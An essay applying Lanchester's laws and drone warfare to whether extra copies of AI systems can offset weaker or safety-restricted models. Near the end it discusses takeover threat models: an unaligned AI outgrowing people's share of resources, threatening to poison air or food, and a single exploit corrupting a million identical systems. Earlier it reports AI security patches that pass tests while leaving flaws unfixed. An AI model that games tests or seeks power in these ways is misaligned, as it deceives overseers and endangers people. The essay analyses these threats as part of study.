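Bronk accepts that drones have transformed infantry combat, but he thinks they look decisive in Ukraine partly because of how the war there is fought. Neither side has air superiority, which would let its aircraft operate freely while keeping the enemy's from doing so. Both lost many of their tanks and elite units early on and have attempted no large armored maneuvers since mid-2023. Small groups of infantry advance slowly through minefields along a thinly held front of more than 600 miles. In these conditions, a cheap weapon that kills a few soldiers at a time is very useful.

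Bronk argues that Ukraine relies on drones largely from necessity. Many of its commanders still prefer artillery and anti-tank missiles for stopping an assault, because they respond faster and destroy vehicles more reliably. Mines and artillery also make drones more effective by forcing Russian troops to spread out and slow down. Despite its skill with drones, Ukraine was still slowly losing ground in 2025, which he blames more on Russian glide bombs than on Russian drones. Each week Russian aircraft release hundreds of these bombs, weighing 500 to 3,000 kilograms, from more than 40 miles behind the front, where Ukraine cannot easily reach the aircraft. The bombs can destroy fortified positions that small drones cannot.

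An air force that controls the sky can strike both cheaply and accurately. Bronk puts the price of a guided bomb at $20,000 to $30,000, about the same as a Shahed, and one jet can drop several on each flight. Existing factories can make these bombs in large numbers. The price excludes the jet, its crew and the missiles that first have to destroy the enemy's air defenses, so the advantage depends on how long the air force can keep flying safely afterwards.

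In a war over Taiwan, distance would be a further problem. FPV drones reach about 15 miles, and even American fighters can fly only 350 to 600 miles from base without refueling. Taiwan could use small drones against a landing force, but American forces in Guam would be too far away. Bronk expects that a one-way drone with enough range and performance would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He points out that China, which could build more drones than anyone, is instead buying crewed aircraft, warships and advanced missiles, and is on course to have about 1,000 J-20s by 2030. China may therefore have both quantity and quality, which would be much worse for the United States than facing either alone.

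Bronk's argument is stronger for small battlefield drones than for long-range ones. In 2026 Iran could still launch missiles and drones even though American aircraft could bomb it night after night. Air attacks reduced its ballistic missile fire early in the war, which partly supports him, but they did not end the threat to American bases.

Bronk and Horowitz agree on more than their titles suggest. Horowitz and Schwartz want a mix of weapons, in which cheap ones overwhelm the defenses so that expensive stealthy ones can reach the main target. Bronk recommends much the same. Ukraine has used cheap drones to saturate Russian air defenses and then hit the batteries with American missiles. Bronk and Horowitz disagree mainly about where extra money should go, which depends on whether an air force can expect to control the air.

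### What limits the numbers

Drone production figures can exaggerate how many drones will fight at once. An FPV drone usually needs a trained operator from launch to impact, so an army with a million drones and 10,000 crews can have only about 10,000 in the air. The rest replace losses without adding to the force in action, so their effect is closer to the linear law than to the square law. Russia has therefore increasingly attacked the operators, whose casualties rose quickly in the spring and summer of 2025. Drones that could find and attack targets by themselves would remove this limit.

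Parts are another constraint, because both sides depend heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. China could slow either side's production by restricting exports. Ukraine's defenses also depend on American satellite services, and restrictions on those services in October 2026 threatened its progress against jet drones, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). Bronk adds that many Western drones, especially from startups, failed in Ukraine because they could not cope with jamming and harsh conditions. A drone that is cheap because it lacks protection against these may need expensive changes before it works.

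Peacetime procurement is slower still. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched its Replicator program to field thousands of expendable autonomous systems within two years (Foreign Affairs, 2025). Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, later called it an excellent start. But the armed forces had received only hundreds of systems by the deadline, according to press reports. Some systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or took too long to build. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control drones from different makers together. Money was probably not the main obstacle, since the program's budget of about $1 billion would have bought more than 28,000 drones at the Shahed's price.

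The Pentagon did better when it copied a weapon that already worked. Its engineers and contractors took apart the Shahed-136 and developed an American version, LUCAS, which went through procurement in 18 months. American forces in the Middle East received it in December 2025 and used it in the first attacks on Iran. Even so, the Pentagon was spending less than 0.5% of its budget on precise mass in March 2026, and Horowitz and Kahn were unable to determine how many LUCAS drones the United States could make.

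## Whether more copies of an AI system can make up for a weaker one

A country that wants more drones has to build each one, but an AI company can copy a trained model for almost nothing. Each copy needs chips to run on, though, so compute limits the number of copies. A company can use its compute for quantity, by running more copies, making more attempts at each problem or letting the model reason for longer, or for quality, by training a better model. How far quantity can make up for a weaker model depends on how much extra compute for running it would match the benefit of a given amount of extra training compute.

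### Training compute and running compute

Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, describes this choice with a simple model. Let T be the compute a company spends on training and I the compute it spends on running the trained model. The analysis assumes that doubling I doubles output, because it pays for twice as many copies. It also assumes that a company can divide T by any factor x and keep the same output by multiplying I by x^c. Together these give

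output = constant × I × T^c.

Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, a model with a tenth of the training compute matches the better model's output if its owner spends ten times as much on running it. Total output is the number of copies multiplied by their quality, as in Lanchester's linear law, so doubling the number of copies doubles output, whereas under the square law it would quadruple it.

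The formula also shows why a richer group may not have to choose between running more copies than a poorer opponent and running better ones. A model is trained once and can then be run in any number of copies, so a company with twice the compute can double both T and I and get four times the output.

Reaching a given output usually takes the least compute when similar amounts go to training and running. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running. If it used 10 for each, it would get the same performance with 20 units instead of 101.

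The exchange rate varies by method, and each method works only over a limited range. The table converts Epoch AI's estimates into multiples.

| Method | Most training compute it can save | Extra running compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 10-fold | about 28-fold |
| Searching ahead through possible moves, as in game-playing programs | about 40-fold | about 40-fold |

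These estimates predate reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. To score 70%, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 1.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words), about 14 times the 111,300 needed by models with the full amount. The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. The difference in compute is probably smaller than the difference in tokens, because models trained with less compute tend to be smaller and use less compute per token.

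Longer reasoning eventually stopped helping in every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, and better-trained models scored higher at any number of tokens. The value of extra reasoning also depended on the task. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one with nine times the training compute of the other. On a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token, while on some easier tests the smaller one gained more. Most of the other comparisons are weaker evidence because the models differed in age and training methods as well as compute.

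### Many attempts at one problem

Repeated attempts at a problem follow the same formula as bombs dropped on a target. If a model has a chance p of solving the problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 1%, 100 attempts succeed about 63% of the time.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
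|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the chance of success per attempt is small, a model with a tenth of that chance needs about ten times as many attempts to be equally likely to succeed at least once. If a model has no chance of success, running more copies doesn't help.

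Much of the recent work on this method, called repeated sampling, goes back to *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which tested an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, on a set of real software problems called SWE-bench Lite. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Repeated attempts with a weaker model could also be cheaper than one attempt with a stronger model. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, solved 26.7% for $51.

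Those 250 attempts solved far fewer problems than the formula would predict from the model's average score. If the model had had a 15.9% chance on each problem, 20 attempts would have solved about 97% of them. Instead, it solved some problems easily and never solved 44% of them, so its chance on most of those was probably about 1% or less per attempt. How much extra attempts help depends on how many problems the model can solve only occasionally, and an average score is a poor guide to that.

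Repeated attempts did not help with some problems. Brown and colleagues gave the Pythia models, an older open family, 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set from programming contests, and none of the models solved a single problem. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. On a set of mathematics problems, the same number of attempts raised one small Pythia model's score from 0.27% to 57%, though some correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

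### Recognizing the right answer

Making many attempts is useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. The software problems came with automatic tests, but most mathematics problems have none. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem with the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of mathematics problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the share for which they could pick out a right answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

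Researchers have tried combining the copies' answers by taking the most common one, by using a second model to score them, and by doing both. A vote works well when the model is usually right. On a yes-or-no question that each copy independently gets right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five copies is right 68% of the time, and a vote of 101 copies is right about 98% of the time. But if each copy is right only 40% of the time, a vote of 101 copies is right about 2% of the time.

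Newer experiments show the same gap. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found that going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 60.3% to 68.9%, while the accuracy of the selected answers stayed near 38%. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested whether a model could pick from its own answers better than a majority vote. When the model's pick differed from the majority's and exactly one of them was right, the model's pick was right at most a third of the time. These were small models, and larger ones may judge better.

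A weaker model also needs a more reliable checker to benefit from extra attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers will be wrong. If the model succeeds on only 0.1% of attempts, about 91% will be wrong. More attempts don't lower either share.

Even a perfect checker cannot help if every answer is wrong. In the main software experiment in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), most of the remaining failures were problems where none of the model's solutions was correct.

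The formula's other assumption, that attempts are independent, often fails too. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, just as every bomb misses if the crew aims at the wrong building. If all the copies misread a question in the same way, a vote among 101 of them is no more reliable than one answer. Mixing different models may help less than it seems. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that models' agreement with one another kept rising, while their agreement with human readers leveled off at about the rate at which two readers agree. Judgments about a text may have no single right answer, so this is only indirect evidence of shared errors, but it suggests that agreement among models is a poor substitute for an outside check.

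### Teams of agents

Copies of a model can also work together as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and send one another messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using nine models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The single agent could take as many steps as the whole team combined. The study tested four ways of organizing a team, such as using a coordinator or letting the agents debate.

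| Task | Single agent's score | Best team, relative to single agent | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all the tasks and team structures. They did well at financial analysis because it splits into parts that agents can work on at the same time, such as news, company filings and business operations. In the crafting game, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object, while a team used much of its budget on messages about work that did not need dividing.

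The small differences in the table may be due to chance. The software test used only 20 problems per model, so the gap between a single agent and the best team was about two problems out of 160. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may coordinate better.

Teams of AI agents often look better than they are because researchers compare them with a single attempt. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found that teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than methods that used several attempts or a similar budget without discussion. In one study, single attempts scored 67.0% and a debate among five agents scored 71.5%. But a vote on the answers the five gave before the debate scored 74.7%, so the debate used more compute and lowered the score.

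A debate can lower accuracy because agents with the right answer may change their minds. Suppose that in each round, 20% of the agents who are wrong become right and 10% of those who are right become wrong. The share who are right then moves toward

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10) = 67%.

A team that starts at 50% improves, but one that starts at 80% gets worse. This may help explain why Kim and colleagues found that teams usually stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the problems.

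Discussion also cannot add information if all the agents have read the same material. It can help if each agent has seen different evidence, but they still have to share it and interpret it correctly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent only part of the evidence for a four-choice question, and the team scored below random guessing.

Discussion requires much more reading as a team grows. If each agent reads every other agent's message, ten agents read 90 messages per round and 100 agents read 9,900. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose and then fell as the team grew, while token use rose with the square of the number of agents. Under Lanchester's square law, a force's fighting strength rises with the square of its size, but here token use rose that way instead.

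Other comparisons had similar results. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team with two to three times the compute of a single agent only tied with it, at 73.9% each. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents did better than multi-agent systems on questions that require several linked facts when both had the same reasoning budget. Most of these experiments used problems that one agent could handle, so they are weaker evidence about projects too large for a single agent, where dividing the work may be the only way to finish in time.

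### How quickly the price falls

The number of copies a group can afford also depends on when it buys them. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, so the price of one o3 answer would buy about 700 from Luna.

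A tenfold advantage in budget is therefore worth about 11 months of falling prices. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, which makes the advantage worth only about six months. Two years later, prices fall 4.7-fold a year and the advantage is worth about 18 months. A group with a tenth of the budget can afford as many copies of a given quality as the richer group could a year or so earlier, if it has access to the newer models. Prices reflect costs only roughly, because AI companies may charge a premium for a new model or sell at a loss.

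Worldwide capacity to run agents also grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound on the number of agents that could soon exist at nearly two billion, but only if they run on cheap models. Some work is still too hard for the best models. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

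### The repair backlog

More copies also do little good if the next step depends on people. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the figures from Anthropic's public records as of November 2.

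| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Only 4% of the 5,276 reports were marked as fixed. The security firm VulnCheck, which compiled the figures, found that the total had grown by nearly 12,000 in the previous eight weeks, while the number of fixes had grown by 15. At that rate, the maintainers would need almost 50 years to clear the reports they already had.

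Human review was also the bottleneck before the reports went out. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which its staff had been able to review only about 6,000. Anthropic then moved some of the work to maintainers by letting them request scans and check the results themselves. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of the 34 reports that VulnCheck examined. Of those 25 reports, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones.

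The ledger makes the backlog look worse than it is. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Some of these companies sped up. Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had more than five times the usual number of patches. Companies with enough engineers could use the extra findings, but many open-source projects could not.

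AI could in principle write the repairs as well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious flaws under a range of conditions. Both models had a low rate of complete repairs. Some of their patches passed the tests but left the underlying flaw in place, so running more copies would have produced more of these false repairs. Six flaws is a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. But until automatic tests can reliably distinguish real repairs from false ones, skilled engineers will have to check the patches, and their number will limit the benefit of running more copies.

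## What the military cases suggest for AI systems under safety restrictions

The Allies could accept a weaker gun on most of their Shermans because they had far more tanks, and the fuel, crews and aircraft to keep attacking. Similarly, a group with much more compute than its opponents could restrict its AI systems to keep them safe, accept that each one is slower or less capable, and compensate by running more of them.

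A company may restrict a model by training it to refuse certain tasks, making it wait for a person's approval before it acts, having a second model check its work, or delaying its release for testing. Extra copies of the model make up for some of these restrictions much better than for others.

### What halving each system would cost

Suppose restrictions leave each system with a fraction h of its unrestricted effectiveness. To match an unrestricted opponent, a restricted group needs 1/h times as many systems as the opponent under the linear law and 1/√h times as many under the square law.

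| Effectiveness left | Numbers needed, square law | Numbers needed, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.05 times | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 1.41 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 10 times | 100 times |
| None, on a task the group needs | no number is enough | no number is enough |

If restrictions halve each system's effectiveness, matching 1,000 unrestricted systems takes 2,000 restricted ones under the linear law, or 1,414 under the square law. The linear law is the better guess for most of what AI systems do, because systems that write software or design weapons do not reduce the number of systems on the other side. The square law might apply if two groups were disabling each other's servers. Even then, if restrictions halved both a system's rate of attack and its ability to withstand attack, its effectiveness would fall to a quarter, and the restricted group would again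 need twice as many systems.

An average loss of half can also hide tasks that the restricted system cannot do at all. One rule might make every task take twice as long, while another makes the model refuse half of its tasks. Both halve the output, but doubling the number of copies makes up for only the first rule. Under the second, the refused tasks get done only if people do them or the group relaxes the rule.

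Human approval also delays decisions. If a system works for an hour and then waits an hour for approval, doubling the number of systems restores the lost output only if the number of reviewers also doubles, and each decision still takes an hour longer. In a carrier battle, the fleet that struck first could win with fewer ships, so in a similarly fast contest, the delay could matter more than the lost output.

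A group with more compute can train a better model as well as run more copies. As a rough rule, output is proportional to training compute multiplied by running compute, so 1.41 times as much of each doubles output and makes up for a handicap that halves it.

### What safety rules cost now

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, puts the real cost far below half. American safety bills such as California's SB 53 require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Alexander estimates that such tests cost about $25 million for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train, or about 0.1%. People at AI labs suggested a figure ten times higher, about 1%, mainly because of staff, complexity and delay. Alexander adds another 1% for the rules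 likely to come next, such as outside audits. A total of 2% would reduce a tenfold American lead in compute to about 9.8-fold.

Alexander estimates that a tenfold compute lead puts the United States one to two years ahead. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, the fall from 10 times to 9.8 times shortens that lead by three to six days. Even rules that doubled the cost of training would leave a fivefold compute lead, which is roughly 8 to 17 months.

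The estimate is good evidence that the present rules for developers are cheap, but it doesn't cover restrictions that make a model refuse tasks or wait for approval, so it gives little indication of what tighter control of the systems themselves would cost. Alexander accepts that later rules could slow American AI substantially, perhaps just as China overcomes its chip shortage in the 2030s.

Chip exports could matter much more. Alexander cites a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if it sold China advanced chips. Under the linear law, halving each system's effectiveness would cancel a twofold lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips would give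 China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

### Time to mobilize

The United States and China are the usual example of a large compute lead, but they fit the argument only loosely because American developers differ in how tightly they restrict their models and China has its own debate about AI safety. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at only about 5% at the end of 2025, but it leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's total.

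The larger economies of the world wars needed time to mobilize, about two years in the American case. American AI chips are already running, and their owners can switch them between jobs much faster than Ford could switch from cars to bombers.

China would need years to catch up in compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the American amount would take about 20 months to reach the present American level, and by then the United States would have moved further ahead. China will probably take longer. Epoch AI expects Huawei, its leading AI chip maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if China cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as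 much usable high-bandwidth memory as China makes, its output in 2028 would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

A lead in model quality lasts a much shorter time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why large compute investors still tend to stay ahead. As chips and training methods improve, a given capability becomes cheaper, so more groups can afford it. For example, the cost of training a model to recognize images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. But the same improvements let the largest investor train a still better model, so that investor is usually the first to discover a dangerous capability, such as automated hacking. By the time a smaller group has that capability, the leader may have found a more dangerous one.

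The leader thus has some time to prepare defenses. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The repair backlog from Anthropic's search for software flaws built up over about the same length of time, which suggests that a seven-month lead can end before defenders have made much use of it. Pilz and colleagues add that the lead could shrink if the leading developers put safety ahead of new capabilities.

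### Surviving the first blow

France lost in 1940 before its alliance could make full use of its larger economy. An attack on the chip supply could do similar damage to a lead in compute, because one Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in AI data centers, according to Stanford HAI. If a war stopped its production, the chips already installed would keep running, but the United States would lose its main source of new ones. China would suffer too, and Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

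AI data centers are fairly spread out. Destroying the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, would remove at most about 7% of the world's AI computing capacity, whereas Egypt lost about 70% of its combat aircraft in one day in 1967. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. That is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, so Colossus 2 must have the capacity of about 1.2 million H100s. Stanford HAI put the world total at 17.1 million, and it has grown since.

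An attacker would also need good reason to think that a first strike would succeed. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz considers whether China might attack the United States to stop it from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. China would have to believe that AGI brings a sudden jump in capability and that coming second is worthless, and it would have to know what to hit and when. Horowitz doubts all of this, and notes that an attacker who was even slightly unsure would do better to try to catch up than to start a war with a nuclear power. He thinks AI companies probably already face cyberattacks every day, so theft or sabotage looks like a more realistic first attack than bombing.

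### Turning compute into useful force

IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* compares compute with oil and steel in the Second World War because compute is scarce, concentrated in a few countries and useful for both the economy and the armed forces. But some resources, such as the income of Britain's colonies, were of little use for the war. Much of the world's compute may also be hard to redirect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most AI compute is outside the leading AI companies. Those companies also compete with one another, while the Allies pooled resources through Lend-Lease.

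According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. A Chinese chip is therefore less useful than a Western chip that performs the same number of calculations per second.

The United States looks weaker at putting AI to use. Horowitz worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs but the government will adopt them slowly, while China may make them later but adopt them faster. Alexander describes a Chinese plan along these lines, to accept models one or two years behind and put them into factories, robots and drones as fast as possible. A better American model that only answers questions in a data center might then matter less than a worse Chinese one that guides drones.

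Safety restrictions could make slow adoption worse. Pilz and colleagues note that AI defenses against hacking might need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval. A cautious group would probably restrict those powers, so the restrictions might handicap it most in defense, where it most needs the extra copies of its AI systems.

### How wide the gap in quality is

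The Allies had more tanks than Germany but not the best ones. The United States now has both more compute and better models. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, so restrictions would erode that lead before they put the United States behind. Roodman and Bye measured a 13-fold annual fall in prices. At that rate, a rival seven months behind pays about 4.5 times as much for the same performance. Restrictions could therefore raise American costs up to about 4.5-fold before the rival could do the same work more cheaply, even if the rival had as many chips.

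Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI vary widely with the measure. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3%, the lowest on record. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI said in July 2026 that its new Kimi K3 model was comparable to the best available American models. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored only 32.2% in a British and American government test of hacking ability, while top American models averaged 76.2%. If these were success rates on equally hard tasks, Kimi K3 would succeed at least once in four attempts about as often as an American model would in one. But there may be some tasks Kimi K3 can't do however many times it tries.

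Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect differences of this kind to become much more important. They argue in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* that intelligence is probably subject to threshold effects. The change from chimpanzee to human intelligence was gradual in human terms but too fast for other animals to adapt to, and industrialization was faster still. A single AI that needed much of the world's compute might discover better algorithms and chip designs. Soon afterwards, a thousand AIs could be running, each smarter than any human and thinking thousands of times faster. The first group to reach this point would lead in both quality and numbers, and an opponent could not catch up by running more of its older systems.

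The evidence is suggestive but thin. Latecomers to industrialization copied the leaders' methods, often within decades, whereas chimpanzees could not study humans and copy theirs. Rival AI developers are more like the latecomers than the chimpanzees, unless the new systems act too quickly for anyone to copy them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think nobody is close to knowing how to make AIs that reliably care about what their designers want. If they are right, the argument is wrong to assume that the larger group can make its AIs safe by using extra compute. The group might have to leave its most capable systems switched off, and then it could not do any task that requires them.

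On some tasks, further gains in quality may also stop mattering. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. As models approach it, smaller groups catch up in quality, but the largest investor can still run more copies, or faster ones. A safety restriction that makes a system slightly worse would matter little near a ceiling. In direct competition, however, it could make the system lose almost every contest, because even a slight difference in quality can be decisive, as it is between chess programs.

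### Attack and defense

Whether extra copies can make up for restrictions also depends on whether they are attacking or defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modeled two sides searching the same software for flaws. Suppose it has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, independently of each other. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number is

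A × (N − D) / N.

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can use 9 that the defender missed. If each side finds 50, the attacker can use 25, but if each finds 90, it can again use only 9. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, because the defender eventually misses few flaws.

The formula also shows when a safety handicap matters. In the table, the defender has seven times the attacker's compute. Without restrictions, it finds seven times as many flaws as the attacker, up to the total of 100. If restrictions halve its effectiveness, it finds 3.5 times as many.

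| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable against an unrestricted defender | Usable against a restricted defender |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 6 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

The handicap does the most harm in the middle of the range, and it does no harm once even the restricted systems can find every flaw. However, the model assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. Because there is a repair backlog, D should for now be the number of repairs, and restricted AI systems may not be able to raise that number much by searching harder.

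In missile defense, if the defender fires D interceptors at A missiles, and each interceptor has a chance P of stopping its target, the number of missiles that get through is A × (1 − P)^(D/A). Doubling both missiles and interceptors doubles the number that get through, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth on both sides to keep favoring the attacker. With two interceptors per missile and a 50% chance for each, a quarter of the missiles get through. If restrictions halved that chance to 25%, the defender would need almost five interceptors per missile, or 2.4 times as many, to get the same result. Halving effectiveness would therefore require a larger increase in numbers than under either of Lanchester's laws. The same arithmetic would apply to AI systems that each make an independent attempt to stop an incoming attack.

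Defense may be harder still in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable model for predicting toxicity might not easily find cures for poisons that a somewhat weaker model helped design. In such fields, the larger group's extra compute might not protect it even if safety restrictions didn't handicap its models.

### Whether the larger side keeps its share

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), gives a more general reason to think that the larger side can keep its lead. In some symmetric games, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could "steal" it. Christiano applies this idea to an unaligned AI, one with goals that people did not intend. Suppose the AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. People could then be divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources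 as the AI, and each group might use a strategy similar to the AI's to gain influence. If every group does as well as the AI, people should expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

The strategy-stealing assumption allows for a small, one-time handicap. If people's systems were half as good at gaining influence in a one-time contest, people would still get about 98%. A handicap on growth would be much more serious. If the AI doubled its resources every year and people needed two years to double theirs, it would catch up in about 13 years. If it started with a seventh of people's resources, it would catch up in less than six. The larger economies benefited from long wars in the world wars, but a long contest would benefit the unrestricted side if restrictions slowed the larger side's growth.

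Christiano thinks the assumption can fail in several ways. People may not know how to build a safe AI that is as capable as an unaligned one. An unaligned AI might also care more about the distant future than most people do and invest more of what it has, which Christiano thinks could give it a one-time advantage. People might even give it their resources because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time. An AI that gained resources this way would resemble Cortés, who built most of his army from local allies.

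Another objection is that a safe AI which defers to its owner will also carry out the owner's mistakes. Christiano answers that it should serve what the owner would want on reflection, such as gaining resources and staying in control of them. But an AI that can reliably determine what the owner would want would already solve much of the safety problem. People also cannot copy some strategies available to an AI. An AI that does not need clean air or food could threaten to poison the air or food supply, while people could not carry out that threat without harming themselves.

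### Where the analogy fails

The Allies overcame higher-quality German and Japanese forces in large part by killing off their veterans, and both countries ran out of trained pilots. This would not work against an opponent with fewer, better AI systems, because anyone with the chips to run more copies can make them almost for free. If one copy failed, its owner could start an equally skilled one at once. The larger group could wear the opponent down only by destroying its chips or cutting off its supply of new ones.

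An AI company can also improve all its copies in one release, whereas the Red Army took about three years to learn how to use its tanks well. A larger group gains more in total because it has more copies to improve, but one mistake can also affect them all. If an opponent finds a way to make one restricted system misbehave, the same method may work on a million, so a large force of identical systems may be much more fragile than its size suggests.

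Safety restrictions are also easier to lift than a weak gun or thin armor is to fix, because an update could remove them from every copy in a day. A group that was losing would therefore not have to accept defeat with inferior systems, as an army might. But if it lifted the restrictions whenever it fell behind, its systems would become unsafe just when a mistake could do the most damage.

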